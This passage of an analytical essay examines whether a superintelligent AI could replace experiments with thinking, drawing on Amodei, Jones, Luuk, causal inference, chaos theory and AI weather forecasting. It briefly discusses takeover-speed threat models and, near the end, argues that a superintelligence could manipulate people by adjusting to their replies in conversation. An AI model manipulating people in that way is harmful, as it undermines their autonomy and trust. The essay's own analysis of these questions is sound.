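The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". *AI can't have tacit knowledge* (Akileish R, 2026) opens with this sentence and argues that AI therefore can't replace people at work. Narayanan and Kapoor argue more carefully that firms keep much valuable knowledge secret and that much of an organisation's know-how exists only in its employees' habits, so no AI can pick up this knowledge by reading.

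*Why Some Sciences Achieve More Rapid Progress* (Spescha, 2026) describes biologists' reports on how to carry out an experiment, which run to many pages. Biologists have few theories about details such as temperature or light in a new experiment, so they find many of the steps by blind trial and error. The report lists the steps they kept, so a reader can repeat the experiment but won't learn much about the attempts that failed.

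It doesn't follow that an AI has to repeat all those attempts. Some knowledge is unwritten only because nobody bothered to record it, and an AI could ask people or watch them. Reed himself mentions that a company might pay factory workers to wear cameras and motion sensors. Other knowledge is tacit because of how human bodies work. A cyclist travelling at speed v and leaning at angle θ stays upright by following a curve of radius

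r = v² / (g tan θ)

where g is the acceleration of gravity. Polanyi observed that cyclists obey a rule like this without knowing it, and that learning the formula teaches nobody to ride. A robot with quick sensors and motors can use the formula directly, although its builders will usually want some test rides to adjust it.

### The reply to Kelly

*Think Twice* (2013) answers Kelly at length, with several cases in which people had everything they needed for a discovery but didn't make it. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had the materials for a hot-air balloon, but the first known one flew in 1783. Greek craftsmen built a geared astronomical calculator around 100 BC, and nobody made anything as complex for another 1,400 years. These cases are good evidence that thought can be what's missing, although someone still had to test the balloon by flying in it.

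The essay is less convincing about how little data a clever mind needs. It cites a study in which half the participants recognised a portrait of Napoleon from 42 pixels, or about 168 bits. But they already knew his face, and picking one face out of 4,096 familiar ones takes only 12 bits. Someone who had never seen Napoleon could not name him from the picture, however clever they were.

*Think Twice* concedes that science can't do without experiments. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, it expects an AI to choose better and faster tests and run many at once, and it adds that the AI could use less material. A higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one learns from a thousand. The paper describes a machine that already tests 1,536 compounds at a time, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. It also suggests dropping a diamond grain in a microscopic vacuum chamber instead of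 dropping weights from the Leaning Tower of Pisa. A one-millimetre fall takes about a seventieth of a second, compared with over three seconds for a fall from the tower.

This works for falling objects because the same law governs short and long falls. It doesn't work when the scientist wants to study the slow process itself. A mouse lives for two or three years, so finding out whether a drug lengthens its life takes about that long, however many mice the laboratory keeps. *Think Twice* proposes chemical networks that imitate a cell and run faster, but somebody would have to check them against real cells, as Kelly said of simulations. Its better answer is that an AI might not need the slow experiment at all, because doctors might be able to repair the damage of ageing without fully understanding how it comes about.

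The essay also predicts that a mind running ten million times as fast as a human one would overcome calendar time. But that speed would shorten only the thinking, just as a faster car shortens only the driving on Yudkowsky and Soares's shopping trip. So *Think Twice* refutes the idea that the number of experiments is fixed, but it doesn't show that an AI could avoid waiting for the ones that remain.

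### A strong claim and a weak one

In his essay, Kelly moves between the strong claim that thought adds little and the weak claim that an agent always needs some trials. He comes close to the strong claim when he writes that thinking is "maybe even a small part" of science. The history of flying machines is evidence against that claim. Spescha recounts how French builders in the early twentieth century tried one design after another in the air, with little systematic research. Later engineers combined theory with wind tunnels and got much more out of each attempt. Spescha is enthusiastic about trial and error, but he says that how fast someone solves a problem depends on the quality of their strategies, not on the number of possible trials.

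The weak claim is much harder to dismiss. Spescha defends it by arguing that every trial has a "blind" part, because if people could foresee the outcome, the knowledge they gained wouldn't be new. But a mathematical proof can be new to everyone and still follow entirely from what people already knew. Routine engineering doesn't always need new trials either. A firm that builds an ordinary road bridge relies on past tests and collapses, so it doesn't build a trial bridge first. The weak claim holds when a plan depends on a fact that nobody has recorded and that doesn't follow from known facts. Curing ageing very probably depends on such facts, and so does launching an unfamiliar product.

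Even if results come only through trial and error, an agent might need few trials or many, and they might be quick or slow. Kelly told readers they could relax because thinkism doesn't work. But his argument would apply equally to an AI that needed three quick tests in a rented laboratory and to one that needed thirty years of clinical trials.

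## The view that intelligence and experiments are complements

Kelly predicted that an AI would have to wait for experiments, but he didn't estimate how much total time better thinking could save. People who see thinking and experiments as complements try to estimate this field by field. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, a former biologist who runs the AI company Anthropic, says he doesn't believe that a superior intelligence would transform the world within days, because building hardware and running biological experiments take time. He finds it equally implausible that such an intelligence would add very little, since he can think of hundreds of problems that a large group of very smart people would solve much faster.

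Amodei applies the economic idea of marginal returns, meaning the gain from adding one more unit of something, to intelligence. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and once it runs out of planes, hiring more pilots hardly helps. Amodei proposes asking, in the same way, how much being smarter would help with a given task, and how soon.

### What limits intelligence

Amodei lists five factors that limit what intelligence can achieve. One is the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments must be run in sequence because each builds on the last. Another is missing data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator measurements to choose between them, and Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do much better, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

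Some systems, such as three bodies moving under one another's gravity, are also too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead. People impose limits too, through laws, habits and fears, which Amodei blames for holding back nuclear power and supersonic flight. Finally, the laws of physics set limits, such as how many transistors a chip can hold per square centimetre before they become unreliable.

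He treats only the laws of physics as absolute. He expects the other limits to constrain intelligence at first, but less over time as it finds ways round them. Researchers might learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals, build instruments to collect missing data, or improve the clinical trial system. He therefore pictures AI in biology as a virtual biologist that also designs experiments, directs people and robots in the laboratory, and invents new methods of measurement, and he objects to seeing it only as a tool for analysing data.

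Amodei thinks a handful of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of progress in biology, and that most of them are methods for measuring or altering living things. He guesses that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, and he gives three reasons. The same few researchers tend to make them repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many came from small projects, and many could have been made years earlier. The first reason is weaker than it looks, because one famous discovery also brings a researcher more money and better students for the next.

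His example of a late discovery is CRISPR, a gene-editing method that researchers adapted from the immune system of bacteria. He says that biologists had known of the bacterial system since the 1980s and took another 25 years to see its use. Japanese researchers found the system's odd repeated DNA sequences in 1987, but nobody knew what they were for. In 2005, several groups noticed that the stretches between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses, and in 2007 an experiment on bacteria used to make yoghurt confirmed that these stretches help protect against those viruses. A cleverer reader might have noticed the match sooner, since it required only comparing existing data. But somebody first had to sequence the viruses, so better reasoning alone could not have eliminated the whole delay.

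Amodei therefore predicts that AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. He is open to getting even 1,000 years' worth in that time, but very sceptical of getting 100 years' worth in one year. This is because many experiments can run side by side, but those that depend on earlier results must run in sequence. Suppose a cure takes ten rounds of experiments, each lasting six months and depending on the one before. The cure then takes five years. Enough laboratories could develop a thousand such cures in those five years, but they could not finish even one in a year.

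### How the genome project got faster

The Human Genome Project, which read the roughly three billion letters of human DNA, is a good case of researchers removing a bottleneck. According to *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003), an announcement by NHGRI, the institute that led the American effort, planners told Congress in 1990 that the work would cost about $3 billion and last until the end of 2005. The project ended in April 2003 and cost $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars.

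The project's targets for reading speed show that its time went into reading the genome. The Department of Energy's *Research Goals* lists a target of 500 million finished letters a year at under 25 cents each. By November 2002 the laboratories were reading over 1,400 million a year at under 9 cents each. One pass through the genome would take six years at the target rate and a little over two at the rate they achieved.

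NHGRI's *The Human Genome Project* credits teams that included engineers and computing specialists, automation wherever possible, and the concentration of work in a few large centres. The Scientist's *The Long Road to Complete the Human Genome Project* also mentions competition from private companies, which helps explain why the consortium decided in 1999 to move its target for a first draft from December 2001 to spring 2000. Ingenuity was therefore one of several causes.

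The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* says that most of the mapping came in the last two years, which can be true only of the finished, highly accurate sequence. The draft of June 2000 already covered 90% of the part of the genome that contains genes, though with about 150,000 gaps. Later work reduced the gaps to fewer than 400, and a sequence with no gaps did not come until 2022.

The project supports Amodei's claim that people find ways round a bottleneck, but this one was relatively easy to get round because researchers can cut DNA into pieces and read them on many machines at once, without waiting for an organism to age. Faster reading also shifted the delay to clinical studies. The number of known disease genes rose from under 100 in 1990 to more than 1,400 in 2003, yet a company that wanted to develop a drug based on one of them still usually needed over a decade of clinical studies.

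### How easily thinking replaces experiments

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. If thinking becomes 10% cheaper relative to experiments, and a laboratory responds by using about 5% more thinking per experiment to get the same results, the elasticity is about 0.5. It would be higher if thinking could replace experiments more easily, because the laboratory would then shift further towards thinking.

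A standard formula shows why the number matters. If T is the amount of thinking, E the amount of experimenting, and the two start out equally important, then

results = (½T^θ + ½E^θ)^(1/θ)

where the elasticity is 1/(1 − θ). Start with T = E = 1, which gives one unit of results, and let T grow without limit:

- With an elasticity of 2 (θ = ½), results grow without limit too, and a laboratory that ran no experiments at all would still get T/4.
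- With an elasticity of 0.5 (θ = −1), results never rise above 2, however much the laboratory thinks.
- As the elasticity approaches zero, extra thinking without extra experiments adds nothing.

Yudkowsky's position implies that the elasticity is above 1 for most problems, while Kelly's strong claim implies that it is near zero. Amodei's view falls in between, with an elasticity that starts low and rises as people find new methods. His view is hard to test because almost any pace of progress would fit it unless someone specifies how fast the elasticity rises.

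The simplest case with a ceiling is a project with a fixed part. If a project takes ten years and half of that is waiting for experiments, then thinking s times as fast gives

time = 5 + 5/s years

Thinking ten times as fast shortens the project to five and a half years. Thinking a thousand times as fast shortens it to five years and two days, and infinitely fast thinking would still leave five years. The project's speed depends on thinking in the same way that results depend on thinking in the formula with an elasticity of 0.5.

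This makes Amodei's forecast look bolder. If waiting makes up half of the next century of biology, 50 years would remain even if thinking took no time. To fit the century into ten years, AI would have to cut the waiting at least fivefold, through faster methods or by running more experiments at once.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones models Amodei's idea. He treats research as a large set of tasks, some for people and some for machines, and combines them with a formula like the one above. In his main example, the elasticity is 0.5 and a third of research spending goes on machines and other non-labour inputs. If all of those inputs became infinitely productive, research would be 2.25 times as fast. Removing a third of the work makes research 1.5 times as fast, and moving the freed money to the remaining human tasks multiplies the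 speed by 1.5 again. If AI can do only half of the non-labour tasks, because the rest need microscopes, materials or buildings, research would be only 1.44 times as fast.

The gains are much larger when AI also takes over work that people do now. With infinitely capable AI, automating a quarter of human research tasks makes research up to 4 times as fast, and automating 90% makes it up to 225 times as fast. A tenfold gain, like the one Amodei predicts, requires automating a little over half. So in Jones's model, it soon becomes more important for AI to do a wider range of tasks than to do each one better.

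Jones defends the low elasticity with an example from economics, his own field. Inverting the matrix for one large statistical analysis by hand would take him a lifetime, and his computer does it in a minute. Economics hasn't sped up nearly that much, so something else must be limiting its progress. He also cites estimates from hundreds of scientific and technical fields, where the typical elasticity is about 0.5. But those estimates are based on differences between the people on research teams, not between machines, and attempts to measure the elasticity in AI research itself have produced conflicting results.

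Jones's figures also overstate the gain where the bottleneck is time. Part of that gain comes from moving money to the slow tasks, which helps if a laboratory can hire more people or buy a second microscope. It doesn't help a biologist who is waiting for a mouse to grow old. Jones expects large gains in pure mathematics and software, where nearly all the work is thinking, and perhaps modest ones in drug development and particle physics. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) sorts fields in much the same way, yet predicts a century of technological progress in under ten years overall.

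### Choosing what to test

Luuk, who works in research at the drug company Pfizer, has built a model in which intelligence only helps an agent choose what to test. The agent faces a pool of hypotheses, and a share r of them are productive. With probability β, which stands for intelligence, the agent goes straight to the best one. Otherwise it picks at random and succeeds with probability r. Its chance of picking a productive hypothesis is therefore

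π = β + (1 − β)r

Suppose one hypothesis in ten is productive. An agent with β = 0.9 succeeds with probability 0.91 and needs about 1.1 tests per success. With β = 0.1, the probability is 0.19 and the agent needs about 5.3 tests, so the stronger agent is about 4.8 times as fast. If half of the hypotheses are productive, the stronger agent is only about 1.7 times as fast, because even a random pick often works. As productive hypotheses become very rare, the ratio approaches its upper limit of 0.9/0.1, or 9.

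Luuk then simulated agents working through 100 real hypotheses, some of which they could test only after confirming others. In most settings he mixed in useless hypotheses as well. A test took one unit of time in the quick settings and 100 units in the slow ones. In two settings, ten of the hypotheses also required a slow approval, as when a second person has to sign off on a change. The averages over 100 runs were:

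| Setting | Time at β = 0.1 | Time at β = 0.9 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% known at the start, quick tests, no useless hypotheses added | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
| 70% known, quick tests, three useless per real one | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 |
| 10% known, quick tests, nine useless per real one | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| The same, with approvals | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| 10% known, slow tests, nine useless per real one | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
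| The same, with approvals | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

A large ratio can be due more to the weaker agent's slowness than to the stronger agent's speed. Between the first two rows, the ratio rises from 1.8 to 7.5 even though the stronger agent gets slightly slower, because the weaker agent wastes far more tests. Luuk uses this to argue against people who expect an AI to gain decisive power within days. Their view requires both a large advantage and a short total time. In his model, a large advantage appears only where there is a lot to search through, which in the physical world usually means slow tests.

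The approvals have the same effect as the hour in the shop. When tests are quick, approvals add 41 units to the stronger agent's time and 56 to the weaker one's, so the stronger agent takes about five times as long, while the weaker one takes little more than 50% longer.

Luuk also ran an agent with β = 1, which always picks the best hypothesis available. It took 9.4 units of time with quick tests and 902 with slow ones. He concludes that slow experiments set a hard limit on how fast progress can be. But the agent needed about nine tests in both settings, so the gap comes almost entirely from his assumption that a slow test takes 100 times as long.

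### What the model leaves out

The ceiling of 9 follows from how Luuk defines intelligence. He gives the weaker agent a one-in-ten chance of going straight to the best hypothesis, no matter how many wrong ones there are. It would therefore need only about ten tries on average to open the lock with 10,000 codes. No ordinary person could do that, because real people's chances get worse as the number of possibilities grows. If the weaker agent instead has β = 0 and picks at random, there is no ceiling. The stronger agent is then 9 times as fast when one hypothesis in ten is productive, and 900 times as fast when one in a thousand is. In Luuk's own simulations, an agent with β = 0.0009 took up to 82 times as long as the one with β = 0.9.

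The definition also overstates what the stronger agent can do. With β = 0.9, the agent would open the lock on the first try nine times out of ten, although nothing on the outside reveals the code. Luuk admits that perfect foresight contradicts the premise that the agent lacks knowledge, and the same objection applies to β = 0.9. A realistic β would depend on how much the available evidence narrows down the answer, and nobody has measured β for scientists or for AI.

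The model also rules out most of what Yudkowsky and Soares expect a clever agent to do, because its agents test one hypothesis at a time, learn only yes or no, and can't change how long a test takes. Luuk calls the fixed test time his strongest assumption. He defends it by pointing out that validating a new method also takes experiments and time. But researchers validate a method once and then use it repeatedly. An agent that needs nine 100-day tests in a row would finish in 900 days. If it first spent 200 days proving that a ten-day test gives the same answers, it would finish in 290. Luuk grants that better instruments could make later tests much faster and that his simulation doesn't capture this.

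Running tests in parallel also lowers the minimum time. If the nine 100-day tests fall into three rounds of three, and only the rounds depend on one another, the work takes 300 days instead of 900. Luuk correctly replies that this can't shorten a long test, but the minimum time then depends on the number of rounds and the length of each (serial depth and latency), not on the total number of tests.

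An agent might also skip a test because it already has good reason to believe the answer. Luuk rules this out because he counts a claim as knowledge only after an experiment has confirmed it. His example is the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists predicted in 1964 and detected in 2012. Yet physicists had relied on the theory containing the Higgs for decades before then, and the theory's other predictions had held up well in experiments. An agent pursuing a result can likewise act on a theory, as long as existing data support it strongly enough.

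## What existing data can and cannot settle

An agent that relies on existing data instead of running a test has to judge whether the data support its answer. There may be too little data, or the data may fit two opposite answers equally well. Even an agent that knows how a system works may not be able to predict what the system will do next month. Better reasoning doesn't remove any of these obstacles, but it often helps an agent work around them.

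### How many results a question takes

An ideal reasoner needs at least ten yes-or-no results to find the right hypothesis among 1,000 equally likely ones, and about 30 to find it among a billion. If the results are noisy, it needs many more.

Suppose an established drug brings 50% of patients down to a target blood pressure, and a new drug does so for 55%. To detect the difference, researchers need this many patients in each group:

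n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 reflect the usual error rates, which allow a 5% chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist and a 20% chance of missing a real one. The part in square brackets measures how much the results vary by chance. The formula gives about 1,560 patients per group. Because it divides by the square of the difference, a drug that helped 60% of patients would need only about 385 per group, while one that helped 52.5% would need about 6,270.

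A better statistician can't learn much more from the same records. Someone who considers 50% and 55% equally likely success rates for the new drug learns, on average, less than 0.002 bits from each patient about which rate is correct.

But a clever agent can often reduce the amount of data it needs. If it already has good reason to give one of the 1,000 hypotheses a 90% chance, it can test that one first and need about two results on average instead of ten. It can also measure more than success or failure. Researchers who compare the blood pressures themselves need just under 1,000 patients per group, if the readings follow a bell curve. If they give both drugs to the same patients at different times, and each patient's readings on the two drugs have a correlation of 0.9, they need only about 100 patients in total. This works only if the first drug wears off before the second one starts.

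Estimates of how much data a task needs can also be far too high when they assume a poor method. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a calculation that forecasting the weather from past records alone would take about 10³⁰ years of data. That calculation assumed a forecaster would search the records for a day almost identical to today. Neural networks instead learn a general rule for how the weather changes over the next few hours, and they can apply what they learn from a storm in one region to storms in another. After training on about 40 years of data, they now beat the best physics-based models on many measures.

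A commenter on *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic* suggests that an AI could also reduce the number of experiments needed in nanotechnology. It could measure a small library of tiny structures and work out the properties of many more, instead of building and testing trillions of them. The commenter still thinks some experiments would be necessary.

### The same records, opposite effects

More data don't help if they are the wrong kind. Imagine a drug that people buy without seeing a doctor. Records cover 2,000 people with the same illness. Of the 1,000 who took the drug, 600 recovered, and of the 1,000 who didn't, 400 did.

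One explanation is that the drug works, and raises anyone's chance of recovery from 40% to 60%. Another is that the drug is harmful but appeals mostly to people who aren't very ill. The second explanation could look like this:

| Illness | Took the drug | Of these, recovered | Didn't take it | Of these, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 900 | 585 (65%) | 100 | 85 (85%) |
| Severe | 100 | 15 (15%) | 900 | 315 (35%) |
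| All | 1,000 | 600 (60%) | 1,000 | 400 (40%) |

In this version, the drug lowers the chance of recovery by 20 percentage points for mild and severe cases alike. But nobody recorded how ill people were, so a researcher sees only the bottom row, which is the same under both explanations. If a health service gave the drug to everyone, 60% would recover under the first explanation and 40% under the second. The researcher couldn't work out which to expect even with two million more records of the same kind.

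The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of questions about causes, which *Causal Direction from Convergence Time* (2026) describes as seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing covers what people observe without intervening, such as how often buyers of a drug recover. Doing covers what would happen if someone intervened, for example by giving the drug to everyone. Imagining covers what would have happened to a particular patient if they had been treated differently.

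In 2022, Elias Bareinboim, Juan Correa, Duligur Ibeling and Thomas Icard published a proof that the trouble with the drug records is the normal case. For some causal models, observations alone settle every question about interventions, because any other model that fits the observations gives the same answers. Their causal hierarchy theorem, which *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) restates, shows that such models have "measure zero" among all possible causal models, which roughly means that a model picked at random would have no chance of being one of them.

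Experiments don't settle everything either, because their results don't always determine what would have happened if someone had acted differently. If half of the patients given a drug recover, and so do half of those not given it, the drug may do nothing, or it may cure half of all patients and harm the other half. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) points out that facts about what would have happened do determine experimental results, and that these in turn determine what we observe, since observing is an experiment in which nobody intervenes.

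The theorem applies to a reasoner that has the observations and no other knowledge of how the system works, so a reasoner can avoid this limit by adding outside knowledge. Even without that knowledge, the theorem shows only that at least one question about interventions can't be answered, and others may still be answerable.

Sometimes an event outside the researcher's control can serve as an experiment. Suppose a delivery strike kept the drug out of one town for a month. Half of all patients normally recover. During the strike, the recovery rate would fall to 40% if the drug works and rise to 60% if it is harmful. By the formula above, records of about 385 patients from the strike and as many from an ordinary month would be enough to detect the change. The researcher has to assume that the strike didn't affect people's health in some other way.

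The physician John Snow used a natural experiment of this kind to study cholera in London in 1854. Two companies supplied water to the same streets, one from a sewage-polluted stretch of the Thames and the other from further upstream. Most households hadn't chosen their supplier with their health in mind. Without having to give anyone polluted water himself, Snow found 315 cholera deaths per 10,000 houses supplied from the polluted stretch and 37 per 10,000 supplied from upstream.

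Knowledge of a mechanism can also rule out one of the explanations. A barometer's needle falls before a storm, but anyone who knows how a barometer works can tell that pushing the needle down won't bring rain. For the drug, it might be enough to find old medical notes that record how ill each patient was, because a researcher could then compare patients who were equally ill. That comparison is reliable only if buyers and non-buyers don't differ in some other hidden way.

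*Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery* (Duraisamy, 2025) argues that an AI can't learn the effects of deliberately disturbing a system by passively observing static data, and must instead interact with the world or a reliable causal model of it. This is right about records like those of the drug buyers, but too strong for an AI that can read about other people's experiments. The theorem limits such an AI only on questions where nobody has intervened, there has been no natural experiment, and no known mechanism gives the answer.

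### When errors keep doubling

An agent may also know exactly how a system works and still be unable to predict it. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every d days, starts at size e, and ruins the forecast when it reaches size E, the forecast lasts for

T = d × log₂(E/e) days

When errors double daily, a measurement 1,000 times as precise extends the forecast by only ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Extending it another ten days requires another thousandfold improvement.

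*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that, because of chaos, there are some things no intelligence could do well. Heninger and Johnson consider a superintelligence that has unlimited computing power and memory but is bound by the laws of physics. They argue that it could not know the exact position of everything, and that in a chaotic system, approximate positions allow accurate predictions only for a limited time. This is their reply to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who wrote in 1814 that a mind that knew every force and the position of everything in nature could calculate the whole future.

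Heninger worked out an example in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* (2023). He considers only the three round bumpers near the top of the table, and assumes perfect circles, no friction and no slope. Each bumper has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between any two is 5 cm. If the ball's path is off by a small distance x, the ball hits the curved bumper at a slightly different point, where the surface faces a slightly different way. The angle of the surface differs by at least x/R, and the bounce doubles this difference, so the ball leaves in a direction that is off by at least 2x/R. By the time it has crossed the gap to the next bumper, its path is off by at least

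(2L/R) × x = 5x

Each bounce multiplies the error by at least five. An error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces, enough to make the ball miss a bumper it should have hit in the centre. Someone who could place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre would lose track of it after about four bounces. Placing it a million times more precisely, to within the width of an atom, would add only eight or nine more. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from doing much better.

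Heninger's argument about predicting the ball's position is convincing, but a player's goal is to score points. He acknowledges that some people are much better at pinball than others, and explains that professionals avoid the chaotic part of the table by catching the ball with the flippers and aiming it up high-scoring ramps that return it. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* replied that control usually looks like this, and that only a fool gets into avoidable situations that require genius.

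An agent can also predict something less detailed. Heninger and Johnson say that the statistics of simple chaotic systems are often predictable even when particular events aren't, so a forecaster who can't predict whether it will rain on 14 July next year can still say how often it rains in July. In *S2S-JEPA*, Dong and Mengaldo (2026) apply a similar idea to weather two weeks to two months ahead. Their AI model ignores fine detail and forecasts only the slowly changing parts of the weather. At five to six weeks, it did better on several measures than the leading physics-based system, run by the European weather centre ECMWF. But Heninger and Johnson warn that the statistics of some chaotic systems also change unpredictably, so this approach doesn't always work.

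### A month of weather, with hindsight

Heninger and Johnson say that detailed weather forecasts become useless after about ten days, and meteorologists have long put the limit at about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) challenged that limit with GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind.

One study ran 732 GraphCast forecasts, starting from reconstructions of the weather at noon and midnight on every day of 2020. It compared each forecast with the weather that followed, calculated which small changes to the starting conditions would have reduced the error, made those changes and ran the forecast again. It repeated this hundreds of times for each forecast, gradually extending the period the forecast had to match. At ten days, the adjusted forecasts had on average 86% less squared error than the originals. The reduction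 was at least 77% in every case, and the changes to the starting conditions were about as large as ordinary uncertainties in measuring the weather. A smaller set of 61 forecasts, adjusted over 32 days, remained useful for 27.5 days and retained some detectable skill for 33.

Vonich and Hakim describe this as proof that starting conditions exist from which a model can forecast a month ahead. They don't claim that anyone could find those conditions at the time. Their method chooses them using the weather of the following weeks, which a forecaster wouldn't yet know. Voosen (2025) also noted in *30-day forecast?*, a news report in *Science*, that the method had worked only on past weather and that other experts were cautious.

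Chaos even makes this kind of fitting easier. If errors double daily, a change to the starting conditions grows about a billionfold in 30 days. That ruins a real forecast, but it lets someone who knows the outcome steer the model towards it with tiny changes at the start.

Vonich and Hakim therefore tried the adjusted starting conditions in a second AI model, Pangu-Weather. If the changes had only corrected mistakes in the weather records, Pangu-Weather should have improved about as much as GraphCast. In four-day forecasts, the error fell by 62% in GraphCast but only 21% in Pangu-Weather. Part of the difference may come from converting the data, since Pangu-Weather accepts only some of GraphCast's inputs. The rest suggests that many of the changes compensated for faults in GraphCast.

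*Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) makes this problem clearer. For 36 dates in 2017, Vonich and Hakim adjusted the starting conditions, the GraphCast weather model itself, or both. Over ten days, changing only the starting conditions reduced the error by 79%, changing only the model reduced it by 76%, and changing both reduced it by 80%. A good fit therefore doesn't show whether the error came from the starting conditions or the model, just as it doesn't show which of the two explanations of the drug records is right.

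Vonich and Hakim then accepted a change to the starting conditions only if it improved forecasts from both GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. Under this rule, the changed starting conditions alone improved GraphCast's forecasts by 31% instead of 79%, while Pangu-Weather's improvement rose from 14% to 21%. So a second source of evidence partly separated the two explanations, although the rule could still miss errors that both models share. Vonich and Hakim say their new results make them less certain that the month-long forecasts show a longer natural limit.

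Other researchers doubt that AI models can reveal the limit. In the formula above, better measurements always extend the forecast, even if only slowly. But in the atmosphere, very small errors seem to grow much faster than large ones, because they begin in clouds and storms and spread to larger weather systems. If the first big improvement in measurement added five days to the forecast, the next two and a half, and each later one half as much as the one before, all the improvements together would never add more than ten days. Meteorologists often reserve the name "butterfly effect" for this stronger kind of limit.

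Selz and Craig, in *Can AI‐Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, tested for this effect by starting several forecasts of the same weather from almost identical conditions, then shrinking the differences to as little as a thousandth of today's usual uncertainty. In a physics-based model, smaller differences stopped extending the forecast at about 12 to 13 days. Some AI models showed no such limit, as if a good enough measurement could extend a forecast indefinitely. In others, the limit came from numerical noise, which in some cases disappeared when the researchers used a different type of computer chip.

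Hassanzadeh and colleagues think AI weather models forecast well but miss the butterfly effect, the rapid growth of small errors, because the data they learn from leave out the smallest and fastest movements of the air. They tested this with neural networks on an artificial system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, predicted them about seven times as accurately as networks trained on everything, but they missed the butterfly effect. On this account, AI models learn how small movements affect the weather on average and avoid the errors that come from tracking them. Pangu-Weather showed a similar pattern. Its version with 24-hour steps gave skilful forecasts for 9.3 days and its one-hour version for only 2, but small errors in the one-hour version grew much more like they do in physics-based models. That comparison is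 weaker evidence, because the one-hour version also takes 24 times as many steps, and each step can add error.

Vonich and Hakim reasonably reply that large weather patterns may depend less on tiny disturbances than meteorologists believe, since their forecasts matched the real atmosphere rather than another run of the same model. They may be right. But the experiment didn't test whether anyone can find a suitable starting point soon enough, which matters more to an agent making plans than whether one exists.

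### Predicting people

Heninger and Johnson suspect that chaos in the brain makes some important parts of human behaviour unpredictable too. Single neurons and small groups of neurons can behave chaotically or quite regularly, and nobody knows which is more typical of a whole brain. More direct evidence comes from attempts to predict what people will do.

In 2020, Matthew Salganik and colleagues published the results of the Fragile Families Challenge. The organisers had data on more than 4,000 American families from a child's birth to age nine, with nearly 13,000 pieces of information on each. They asked 160 research teams to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, material hardship and eviction. Compared with guessing the average for everyone, the best entries reduced the squared error by only about 20% for grades and hardship, and by about 5% for the other four outcomes.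 A simple formula with four variables did almost as well.

These results are old, and the teams used the machine learning of the time. The challenge also doesn't show why prediction failed. The teams knew the outcomes for only about half of the families, which is little data for learning which of nearly 13,000 variables matter. The surveys could also have missed what mattered, such as a particular teacher, or the outcomes may have depended on unforeseeable events after age nine, such as an accident. Better reasoning would help with the lack of data and perhaps extract more from the surveys, but it wouldn't predict those events.

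AI has since become good at forecasting public events. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a test called ForecastBench that compares AI models with superforecasters, people with an excellent forecasting record. ForecastBench uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025, the institute reported scores of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the best AI model, GPT-4.5. It expected AI to catch up around the end of 2026 if the trend continued. In the summer of 2025, an AI system from the British company Mantic came eighth in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people.

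Someone who was always 91% sure and right 91% of the time would score roughly 0.081, and someone at 89% would score roughly 0.101. So the best AI was already close to the best people, but these are mostly questions about the coming days, weeks or months, and many are fairly easy. Matching superforecasters wouldn't show that anyone can foresee how a new product will sell in three years, or that the best people are near the limit of what is possible.

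### Correcting instead of predicting

An agent that can measure and correct its errors often doesn't need a long forecast. Suppose an agent's position is off by one millimetre and the error doubles every day. If the agent follows a fixed plan for 30 days without checking its position, it ends up more than 1,000 kilometres off. If it instead measures its position once a day and corrects it to within a millimetre, it is never more than two millimetres off, however long it continues.

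The same would be true of Heninger's pinball if the player could steer the ball. With a camera that located the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre and a magnet that corrected its path after every bounce, the error would grow to about half a millimetre before the next correction. The player could keep the ball between the bumpers for hours without being able to predict its position 12 bounces ahead. People who object that a chaotic world would still be controllable are right about cases like this. But this is closed-loop control, in which each correction depends on feedback, so the agent's success doesn't show that it could do without trials.

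Correction works only if feedback arrives before the error has grown too large and the agent can act strongly enough to undo it. If the agent in the millimetre example could measure its position only every ten days, it would be about a metre off at each measurement. A weather forecaster gets new measurements all day but can't change a storm's path. A shopkeeper who can't predict next year's demand can still change the order every week.

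This also weakens Heninger and Johnson's suggestion that a superintelligence would find it harder to manipulate people if it couldn't predict how they would respond. Unpredictability would protect someone from a manipulator who had to write out the whole conversation in advance. But in a real conversation, the manipulator hears a reply every few seconds and can change course.

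## Planning inside a model of the world

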